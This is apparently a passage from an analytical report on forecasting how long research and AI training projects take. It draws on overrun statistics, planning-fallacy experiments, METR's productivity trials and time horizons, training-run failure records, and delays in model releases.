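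The tail of the cost overruns is too heavy for a single lognormal, but a single power law doesn't describe it well either. As the starting point of the tail moved outwards, the fitted power-law exponent would stay the same under a power law and rise under a lognormal. In the cost data it fell, from 3.2 for all overruns to 2.3 for those above twice the budget, and to less than 2 for starting points between about 7 and 19 times the budget.

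Pooling projects with different σ values would produce such a fall, because the least predictable projects make up a growing share of the tail further out. (Bernhardsson's t-distribution comes from the same kind of mixture.) Flyvbjerg and colleagues looked for signs of mixing and found no significant differences between projects of different size, type or duration, or between companies and government agencies. This is evidence against mixing along those lines, but projects may differ in predictability in ways nobody recorded.

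They propose another cause, a chain reaction in which trouble in one component spreads to the components that depend on it. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each, and a power law fitted the results only above about 29 times the budget. In the real data, the power law starts at twice the budget, so the simulation does little to explain most of the tail.

Abandoned work is mostly missing from these analyses. Vazquez and colleagues used only finished activities. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects because organisations seldom track how they ended, and argue that including them would make the overruns look worse. At SiP, a request too big to estimate properly became a placeholder with a rough figure. If the client wanted the work, the company usually cancelled the placeholder and created several smaller tasks, so nobody could compare the original estimates for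 many of its vaguest large jobs with outcomes. A research group that redefines a stuck project as three new ones would leave a similar gap in its records.

### Does σ stay constant as tasks become projects?

In the SiP data, σ seems to rise with the size of the task. Jones and Cullum report the arithmetic and geometric means of the actual hours. For a lognormal distribution, the arithmetic mean divided by the geometric mean is exp(σ²/2), so σ can be estimated from the two means.

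| Estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Implied σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1.36 hours | 1.1 hours | 0.65 |
| 100 hours | 63 hours | 38 hours | 1.0 |

The first row covers about 1,500 tasks, and the second probably covers far fewer. The second may also include rough placeholders that a client approved without further analysis. Still, the increase is evidence against a fixed σ. *Task estimation* claims that the spread is the same for tasks of every size, but its examples range only from 2 to 13 hours. If σ rose steadily with the logarithm of the estimate, as the two SiP figures suggest, it would grow by only about 0.14 over that range, which is easy to miss on a chart.

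Tasks estimated at one hour took slightly longer than that on average, while tasks estimated at 100 hours took much less. Some of this difference may be a statistical artefact. An unusually large estimate is more likely than a small one to be too high by chance, so tasks with large estimates will tend to finish early even if developers judge tasks of every size equally well.

The spread looks narrower for whole projects than for most tasks. The commenter's P10, median and P90 of one, two and four times the estimate imply a σ of 0.54. For IT schedules, σ can be roughly estimated from the fitted exponent, which depends on the average logarithm of the overruns. If the median project finished on time, a lognormal with a σ of about 0.6 would give the same average. Both figures are below the 0.73 for SiP tasks and well below the 1.06 for CESAW.

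If errors in the tasks were independent, projects would be far more predictable than this. The total for 100 independent tasks with σ = 1 would have a σ of only 0.13. In Lo's approximation for correlated tasks, σ² for the total of many such tasks approaches their correlation ρ, so a σ of 0.54 implies a correlation of about 0.3. Undiscovered work that varies from project to project could also produce a σ this large.

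There is little evidence that the spread keeps shrinking as projects grow. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the cost tails of small, medium and large projects. None of these studies measured AI training projects, but if the same holds for them, a bigger project won't be more predictable just because it has more parts.

These σ values are for working time and also can't be applied to calendar time. Jones found that, among the 1,211 projects in the new collection, those with the same number of working hours differed by about a factor of ten in the number of days from start to finish. Team size, which a planner would usually know in advance, probably explains much of that difference, but interruptions and waiting are harder to foresee.

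### Reference class forecasting in practice

Planners can use such records without choosing a curve at all. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who studied optimism in planning, proposed correcting for it by looking at similar past cases. Flyvbjerg is the best-known advocate of the resulting method, reference class forecasting. For durations, it usually works as follows:

1. Collect finished projects of the same kind.
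2. Divide each actual duration by the planned one.
3. Sort the ratios and find the percentile that matches the level of safety needed.
4. Multiply the new plan by that ratio.

If the researcher's six weeks is her plan and the commenter's projects are her reference class, her median becomes 12 weeks and her P90 becomes 24. If the ratios are also lognormal, the 20 weeks she gave as her P90 is only about a P83. This only illustrates the method, since her work may differ a lot from the commenter's projects.

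The method assumes that projects in the class have the same distribution of ratios whatever their planned length. The SiP tasks didn't, and Vazquez knows of no argument that justifies dividing by planned duration. He suggests dividing the delay by his own formula, which is based on the number of activities and the longest one. When he does, 16% of his projects have a delay above the most common value, compared with 30% when he divides by planned duration. But he calculated these delays with the same model that the formula comes from, so the comparison doesn't show that the formula would work better on real delays.

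Vazquez and colleagues argue that activities are comparable when they share the same risk factors, such as planned duration, dependencies and type of work. By that standard, most software and construction records are a poor reference class for open-ended research. The closest case they cite is a study of doctorates, which took an average of ten calendar months longer than expected, and sometimes five years longer. On a four-year plan, those would be ratios of 1.2 and 2.25, a modest overrun compared with many software projects. However, students who never finish have no final ratio. Students can also often build a thesis around whatever results are available, which a team that has to solve one particular problem can't do.

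## Experiments on how people estimate time

Company records rarely show what a developer was asked to estimate or how sure she was of her answer. In an experiment, the researchers choose the question, so they can compare a best guess, a worst case or a stated level of confidence with what happened. None of the experiments below followed an alignment project. The closest evidence comes from software and machine-learning tasks that took no more than about 30 working hours each.

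### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student predicted when they would submit it. They also gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible, and another assuming everything went as poorly as possible.

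| | Average, in calendar days | Students who finished by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction if everything went well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Prediction if everything went badly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The average thesis took 1.6 times as long as the best estimate, and only about half the students finished by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, when the records stopped. If two semesters are about 240 days, including the four at that lower bound raises the average actual time to about 75 days. The percentages already count them as late.

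The students' predictions were still informative. Those who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

These are calendar times, so they include the days before a student started work. In a later experiment in the same paper, students given no special instructions took 6.8 days on average to finish a computer tutorial that required about an hour of work. So the planning fallacy in these studies is partly a misjudgement of when people will start, and it may be smaller for estimates of working time.

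Deadlines had a strong effect on when students finished. In another of the experiments, 62 students had a school project with an external deadline, on average 12.9 days away. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11. The deadlines had a correlation of 0.82 with the students' finishing times but only 0.23 with their predictions. A research paper aimed at a conference may follow the same pattern, but an open-ended problem has no such deadline.

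Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to speak their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71% of the thoughts concerned plans for the work, 7% past experience, and 3% possible problems.

The tutorial experiment tested whether thinking about the past would make students' predictions more accurate. One group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and their predictions were about as optimistic as those of students who hadn't been asked to. Another group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described a plausible way that could happen. This group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of the students given no special instructions.

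But the predictions were no more accurate. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 1.9 days in the group that made the connection and 1.8 days in the group with no instructions. Some predictions that would have been too short had become too long. In curve-fitting terms, the exercise corrected the median but didn't reduce σ. The students also shouldn't have copied their past exactly. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and predicting the same here would have been far too pessimistic.

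*Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, cites studies that found underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks. But the bias isn't universal. The median overrun ratio for developers in the SiP records was 1, and when Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when someone else would finish, they predicted later times than the actual ones.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also caution that selection can produce overoptimistic predictions even when the people making the estimates aren't optimistic. Suppose ten teams estimate the same job, with no overall bias and independent errors with a σ of 0.5. The lowest estimate will typically be less than half the correct figure, so a manager who always picks the lowest should expect projects to take about twice as long as estimated.

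### How sure is "90% sure"?

The researcher's curve depends on twenty weeks really being her P90. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen write that people tend to overestimate how accurate time predictions are. As remedies, they discuss asking for ranges in a different way and giving people feedback on their accuracy.

The thesis students gave ranges that were far too narrow. Only 38% of them finished between their best-case and worst-case dates, although the two dates should have covered nearly every outcome. On average, the worst case was 1.4 times the best estimate. The researcher's twenty weeks is 3.3 times her six weeks, so her range may well be safer, but we can't tell from its width alone whether it is wide enough.

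Some of the experiments reversed the question. Students first predicted a finishing time and then said how certain they were of meeting it.

| Task | Average stated certainty | Finished by the predicted time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School projects planned for the next week | 74% | 37% |
| Other projects planned for the next week | 70% | 43% |
| School projects planned for the next two weeks | 84% | 44% |

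A student who felt 74% certain had therefore named a date closer to a P37. Stated certainty only weakly predicted who would finish on time in the two one-week rows, and did not significantly predict it in the last row. So naming a date first and then giving it a probability doesn't make people well calibrated.

These students were judging their own best guesses, so their results don't show how often a professional's P90 fails. A research group can check this using its own past forecasts, but it needs many. Even if its P90s are accurate, ten independent projects will include two or more misses 26% of the time. With twenty projects, five or more misses would be suspicious, because accurate P90s produce that many only 4% of the time. But if the group's P90s are really P75s, a mistake that would triple the researcher's mean, it has only a 59% chance of seeing five or more misses. Few alignment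 teams have twenty finished projects with recorded forecasts, so most couldn't detect this error from their own records.

### Forecasting work done with AI

A forecaster whose team uses AI tools also has to estimate how much time the tools will save. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested such estimates in a randomized trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

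Sixteen developers listed real bug fixes, features and other work for large codebases that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks where possible. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use the tools for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two working hours on average, and reported their own times, including time spent on any changes after review.

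| Source | Effect of AI tools on working time |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' forecasts beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | 20% less |
| Economists' forecasts | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecasts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect is 2% to 39% more time with AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group happened to be slightly longer, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.

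If the forecasts without AI were right on average, a task expected to take 100 minutes without AI would be forecast to take 76 minutes with it but actually take 119, an overrun ratio of about 1.6. The developers made much the same mistake after doing the work, so experience alone didn't correct it. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

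In the trial, the correlation between forecasts for individual tasks and actual times was 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. Becker and colleagues conclude that developers were broadly well calibrated about the relative length of tasks. A planner needs a stronger kind of calibration, since the correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every task took exactly three times its forecast. These correlations show that the developers could tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but not whether their forecasts fell at the median, and the trial didn't ask for a P90.

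The slowdown in the first trial probably doesn't hold for current tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than the measured ones. It also thinks developers gained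 more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Working time was also hard to measure in the follow-up, because some developers started an AI agent on one task, worked on another while they waited, and then found it hard to say how long each had taken. A group that works this way may find calendar time easier to record.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for larger time savings within the follow-up data. Tasks took 12% less time with AI when developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and 5% less otherwise, so the forecasts may partly predict where AI helps. But a 12% saving amounts to an hour only on tasks that take more than eight hours, so the savings fell short of the forecasts unless the tasks were that long. The evidence is weak because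 TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting and gives no confidence intervals.

Projects that predate these tools may therefore have taken longer than similar projects would now, but planners have no reliable factor for correcting estimates based on them.

### How long would a person take?

METR also times skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on tasks so that it can compare AI systems with them. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which estimates the median if the times are lognormal. If no one succeeds, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help.

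When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had only estimates for the other 26.

In March, METR (2026) analyzed how noisy these figures are, modeling the errors as lognormal. It found that the time one person takes varies around the task's typical time with a σ of 0.78. For researchers' estimates, made before the measured times were available, σ is 1.05, and about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the typical time. That σ is close to the 1.06 calculated for the CESAW software tasks, and it comes from work much more like AI research.

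Someone forecasting how long a particular person will take on such a task faces both kinds of error. If the errors are independent, the combined σ is √(0.78² + 1.05²), or 1.3. It could be as low as 1.05 if METR's figure for estimates already includes some of the variation between people. With a σ of 1.3, the P90 is more than five times the estimate.

Even that may be too narrow, since it covers only tasks that somebody completed. METR (2026), in a January post on the limits of its method, says it leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Treating them as censored cases would make the tasks look longer. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an extreme example. A task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every duration equally likely, would get about the same measured time as one that takes anywhere from 1 to 100.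 If everyone gives up after 10 hours, for instance, the successful times look the same for both tasks, even though 91% of attempts at the second have failed.

METR's analysis also points to an error in the opposite direction. The longest recorded times are probably too high by chance, as the largest SiP estimates may have been. These two errors may partly cancel out for long tasks, but nobody knows which is larger.

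METR says its task lengths would be about 25% longer if it used the ordinary mean of the successful times. Its figures are therefore too low for budgeting the total time of many such tasks, even if they are good estimates of the median.

### What a time horizon measures

METR uses these task lengths to calculate a "time horizon" for each AI system. If a task takes a person time *t*, it models the system's chance of success as

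P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, the AI model with the longest 50% horizon in March 2026, had an *h* of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. On tasks that take a person three hours, the formula gives it a 70% chance of success. The uncertainty is large, often a factor of two in each direction.

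In this formula, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and the curve shows how often the system succeeds. The 12-hour horizon is not the median time the system needs, though it is easy to misread that way because the formula has the same shape as a log-logistic distribution of durations. METR says that AI systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. The horizon is also not the length of time that a system can work by itself.

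A forecast of how long a task takes can leave out the chance that an AI agent will fail at it. Suppose, in an invented example, that a task would take a person 12 hours. An agent spends one hour on it, a person spends two hours checking the result, and if it is wrong, the person does the whole task by hand. With a 50% chance of success, the job takes either 3 hours or 15, with a mean of 9. A lognormal distribution can't represent these two outcomes well because it has only one peak. If the chance of success is only 25%, the mean rises to 12 hours and the agent saves no time on average.

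The chance of success on a real project may well be lower than METR's tests suggest. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, performance is substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Performance also varies by type of work, with time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

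Forecasters couldn't predict how long a project will take from time horizons alone, even if they extrapolated them correctly. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. METR says that to convert a time horizon into an estimate of time saved, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

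## Training runs: what machine records show

A developer can calculate most of a training run's length in advance, because it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before the run starts. The calendar time from the first update to the last is

run time = total compute / (chips × peak speed × utilisation × share of time available).

Total compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run needs. Peak speed is the most operations a chip could do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak the training code reaches. The last factor is the share of calendar time spent on useful training rather than on failures, restarts and repeated work.

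Meta published most of these figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, and each managed about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41% of its peak. Hence:

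3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days.

Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training, so the estimate rises to at most 75 days. The actual run probably took somewhat longer, because part of it used only 8,192 chips. Each chip reached 430 trillion operations per second in that part, so the whole run would have taken 125 days on 8,192 chips, excluding downtime. Doubling the number of chips therefore cuts the time by slightly less than half.

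Utilisation is hard to know before a run starts. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean infrastructure company Lablup, describes the training of a 102-billion-parameter model. Processing speed, presumably per chip, fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when the job grew from 16 servers to 60, and engineers had to tune the code to recover it. Tests on two to four servers had also failed to reveal a storage bottleneck that appeared at 60. Forecasts based on small tests can therefore underestimate how long a run will take.

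A forecast made on the first day of a run can overestimate how long the run will take. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs on 9,600 chips during which engineers kept improving the code. Utilisation ended up 1.25 times its starting level in the first run and 1.58 times in the second. If utilisation rose steadily, a forecast based on the initial speed would have been about 12% too long for the first run and 29% for the second.

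### Failures and checkpoints

The chips in a run usually work in lockstep, so one broken chip stops them all. If each server fails independently at a constant rate, then

time between failures = 1 / (servers × failures per server per day).

Doubling the number of servers halves the time between failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found that this matched the larger jobs in 11 months of records from two Meta clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from a Meta job on about 32,000 chips. The table assumes eight chips per server.

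| Source | Chips in the job | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 480 | 7.1 | 56 hours |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 16,384 (projected) | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |

The rates differ by a factor of three, partly because people count failures differently. Lablup's count includes runs that operators ended themselves. Wan and colleagues write that hardware failures interrupted Llama's training every 2.78 hours, but that figure covers all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults interrupted it about every four hours. The formula also doesn't fit every measurement. Kokolis and colleagues report 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024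 chips, but their overall rate implies 29 hours.

To limit the damage, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else it needs to resume. After a failure, the run repeats only the work since the last checkpoint, which is half the interval on average. Suppose that saving takes time δ, checkpoints are *T* apart, and failures are *M* apart on average. The share of time lost is then

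δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

Saving more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when

*T* = √(2δ*M*).

On Lablup's cluster, saving took about 18 seconds during the main phase and failures came 56 hours apart, so the best interval between saves under the Young–Daly rule was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes, about three times that interval, and lost 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%. Across 23 abnormal endings, the average loss was 0.98 hours of training, close to the 1.1 hours expected under the rule.

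The rule assumes that a failure is equally likely at any moment. *CPR* (2020), a study of recommendation models at Facebook, found roughly this pattern, except that jobs were much more likely to fail just after they started, probably because of setup mistakes.

Restarts also take time, and at the largest scales this matters more than the repeated work. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips and a restart time of up to ten minutes. Just connecting the chips to one another takes about 200 seconds at that size, compared with 17 for 16,000 chips. Only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would go to training. They divide the chips into groups that train on different data, so that when a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. Salpekar and colleagues report that this raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

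The 18-minute estimate may be pessimistic. At the failure rate in the paper's own 32,000-chip job, a 100,000-chip cluster would fail about every 50 minutes. Even if each failure meant a ten-minute restart of the whole cluster, training would still take up 80% of the time. Without the new method, a run would take 1.25 times as long as one with no failures, or 2.3 times as long if the 18-minute estimate is right.

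### Why hundreds of failures add so little uncertainty

Meta counted its 466 interruptions over 54 days of Llama's training, and 419 of them were unexpected. If the run lost 10% of its time, the most that Meta's figure allows, each interruption cost 16.7 minutes on average. Suppose that interruptions arrive at random and that the losses are independent and exponentially distributed. The standard deviation of the total loss is then

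16.7 minutes × √(2 × 466) = 8.5 hours,

or 0.65% of the 54 days. If the losses instead follow a lognormal with a σ of 1.5, which has a much longer tail, the figure is 1.4%. So the spread is roughly 1% of the run either way. In the researcher's six-week project, σ was 0.94, but here it would be about 0.01.

The spread is small because long and short losses largely cancel out over hundreds of interruptions, and because at least 90% of the time isn't subject to this variation. Automation also kept most losses short, since only three interruptions required significant manual work. The 1% figure is a calculation, and Meta would have to repeat the same run many times to measure it.

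### Losses that don't average out

If a planner assumes the wrong average failure rate, the error affects the whole run. On the larger of the two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug and a few servers with bad network links caused some of the increases. If Llama's failure rate had been twice as high throughout, the share of time lost would have risen from 10% to 20%, and the run would have taken 84 days instead of 75. By comparison, random variation in the run's length is less than one day.

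Training time is especially hard to predict on new clusters. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models on machines that had never been in regular use. According to the report, this made faulty chips more likely and required extra maintenance and tests. After each error, someone had to requeue the job by hand.

A few bad machines can cause many failures. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job, often because operators suspected it of slowing the others. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. Until someone removes such a machine, each restart can run into the same fault.

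Automatic restarts don't help if the cause of the failure is still there. One job on Lablup's cluster trained for 25 hours and then failed 30 times in a row. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-chip job that failed and went back into the queue 35 times, interrupting other people's jobs 548 times.

Delays also depend on when people can respond. When Lablup's operators restarted training themselves, the median downtime was 3.3 hours, but the longest was 53 hours, because some failures happened at night or on weekends. That one outage is about six times the standard deviation calculated for all the time lost in Llama's 54 days.

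A chip can also slow down without failing, and then the others have to wait for it. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a 2024 study in which Tianyuan Wu and colleagues found such slowdowns in 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips, with an average delay of about 35%. A developer that forecasts from the chips' normal speed would leave out these delays.

Silent data corruption, in which a fault produces wrong numbers without stopping the run, is the hardest kind of fault to find. In one case at ByteDance, engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to find the faulty machines. Wan and colleagues report that runs with invalid numerical values took an average of 71 minutes to recover after the fault had been located, compared with 93 seconds for a common type of chip software error. If corruption goes unnoticed for days, the team may have to return to a checkpoint from before it began, losing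 more than the work done since the last checkpoint.

Even when every chip works, training can also diverge, meaning the model's error starts to rise instead of fall. Engineers may then go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some data or change the settings. Meta saw few sudden rises in Llama's error and never had to intervene to correct divergence. It had chosen a simple model design to keep training stable, so a run with a more experimental design may be less stable.

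In the worst case, the team starts again from the beginning. Suppose a run has a 5% chance of one such restart, equally likely at any point. The mean rises by only 2.5%, and the median and P90 barely change, but the P99 is 1.8 times the planned length. A lognormal fitted to the median and P90 would leave out almost all of this risk, because most of these runs finish on schedule and a few take much longer.

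Meta spent 56% of the training time of OPT-175B, an older language model, dealing with failures, according to a review by Duan and colleagues cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). At that rate, a run takes 2.3 times as long as it would without failures.

### Why job logs are a poor reference class

Clusters keep records of millions of jobs, but most of these are nothing like a large training run, so the spread of their durations is a poor basis for forecasting one. Kokolis and colleagues analysed about four million jobs, and more than 40% of them used a single chip, for tasks such as developing code or evaluating a model. Only 60% of the jobs on the larger cluster completed, while 24% failed and 10% stopped to make way for more important work.

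Long runs also appear in the logs as several separate jobs. Those clusters stopped every job after seven days, so a 75-day run would appear as at least eleven jobs even if nothing went wrong. At ByteDance, one model's training on 1,000 chips ran in 28 separate stretches over ten days. Engineers ended some of them on purpose. Across all of ByteDance's training jobs over three months, 17% of recorded incidents were deliberate stops to change code or data.

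Sessions vary widely in length, even within one project. Lablup's cluster ran 224 large sessions in 73 days. If each used 60 servers, only one could run at a time, and the average session lasted less than eight hours. The longest lasted 223 hours. Only 13 of the 104 sessions that people started manually reached the training stage.

The spread of job durations on a cluster reflects the mix of jobs its users ran and doesn't measure how accurately anyone predicted those durations. A one-hour test and a 75-day run can both finish exactly on schedule, even though they make the spread very wide. A planner would need overrun ratios for whole runs, measured from the first attempt to the final update, and none of these reliability studies reports them.

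### The longest worthwhile run

Epoch AI's limit of about nine months comes from a simple model of a developer with a fixed deadline, which can train for longer only by starting earlier. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, the effective compute from a run of length *L* is proportional to

*L* · exp(−*gL*).

This is largest at *L* = 1/*g*. Since improvements in hardware and algorithms multiply, *g* is the sum of the logarithms of their yearly growth factors. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The longest worthwhile run is therefore

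1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

The interval around this estimate is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because the rate of algorithmic progress could be anywhere from a factor of 2 to a factor of 6 per year.

The result is an upper bound, and developers have good reason to stay well below it. In this model, a run half as long as the optimum still gets 82% as much effective compute. Giving up the other 18% may be worth it to release a model four months earlier.

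If training times keep growing by 1.4 times a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating the trend back to July 2024 gives a training time of about 3.3 months, somewhat longer than the 75 days calculated for Llama. The largest Salamandra model, which is outside the frontier, had a much longer expected training time of about 215 days, or seven months, by its developers' estimate.

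Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs would reach that length around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. It also says competition between products could keep runs shorter, while slower progress in hardware and algorithms could make them longer.

Past developers don't seem to have chosen run lengths the way they do in the model. In a compilation of 95 earlier runs, the average run used a type of chip about two and a half years old, and there was no consistent trade-off between longer runs and better hardware. New chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually doesn't lead to better hardware. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run, which makes it less costly to buy them late.

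Epoch AI acknowledges that its model assumes smooth progress, but doesn't expect sudden jumps to change the conclusion much. It argues that anyone buying chips still gives up the chance to buy better ones later. This argument supports the limit as a rough bound, but doesn't show that the formula can predict how long a particular developer will train, and the objections suggest that it can't.

If runs stop getting longer, developers who want to keep increasing compute at the same rate will have to add chips faster. That would also increase the number of failures per day, unless the chips become more reliable.

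### Reinforcement-learning stages

Developers now often follow initial training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. The run-time formula still applies, but utilisation is lower because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. In a cost analysis, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for initial training.

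If such a stage needed a tenth of Llama's compute and ran on the same 16,384 chips, it would take about two weeks at 20% utilisation and almost eight weeks at 5%, not counting downtime. If those two durations were the P5 and P95 of a lognormal, σ would be 0.42, about forty times the value for random failures in Llama's training.

A developer that has run similar stages should know its own utilisation much better than an outsider. It could also measure the speed in a short test, although Lablup's storage problem suggests the test should use the full cluster.

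## Training projects from plan to release

The run is the most predictable part of a training project. No formula gives the length of the other stages, from preparing software and data to deciding whether to release the model. Outsiders know about these stages mostly from executives' statements and news reports. All durations below are calendar time.

### Before and after the run

OpenAI worked for about two years on GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, which summarises a talk by the team, counts the two years up to the start of the training run, while other summaries count them up to the release. If the run took 75 days, the figure calculated for Llama, it took up about a tenth of a two-year project. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its original schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether the project ran late.

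Some of the preparation went into software. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the team couldn't have trained the model on exactly the same software as GPT-4.

The time between the end of a training run and release is easier to study at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because Musk often announces dates. A vendor's blog post, Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), reported that Musk said on 25 May 2026 that a new model had finished training and was two to three weeks from release. On 28 June the same model, now called Grok 4.5, was only entering private testing at two of Musk's other companies, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Mullick's *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (2026) gives a planned release date of about 7 August for its successor.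 9to5Mac reported the release on 12 August.

| Model | Forecast | Outcome | Overrun ratio for the remaining time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 25 May: two to three weeks | Still unreleased after 34 days | More than 1.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 28 July: about 10 days | Released after 15 days | About 1.5 |

The first ratio is a lower bound and uses the three-week end of Musk's range. Two announcements by one executive, who gains from optimism, can't establish a typical ratio, but they do show that a forecast can be wrong by half or more even after the training run is over.

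Musk gave more specific reasons for the next delay, which affected Grok 4.8. In November 2026, the model had finished its initial training and was going through reinforcement learning. Musk said that xAI had rewritten its software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, "which took some extra time" (The News International, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*). He added that the example answers used to fine-tune the model had needed a lot of cleaning. OpenAI also had to change its software for GPT-4.5, so it seems safer to assume that an ambitious new model will need some work of this kind than to treat xAI's rewrite as a one-off.

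### Waiting until the model is good enough

Meta planned to launch Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. The launch was moved to June and then to "fall or later". The Wall Street Journal's sources said that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta had never publicly committed to a date, according to Nusca (2025), *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, so both the plan and the delay come from press reports. Those reports date from May 2025, when the model was still unreleased, so they give only a lower bound on the project's duration.

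Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at a conference in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro was due in June, according to Outlook Business' *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro release over coding issues*. It was still unreleased on 3 September, although Google had shipped four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). By October Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (United Daily News, 2026). The Flash releases would have been a misleading reference class for the Pro model, even though they came from the same company in the same months.

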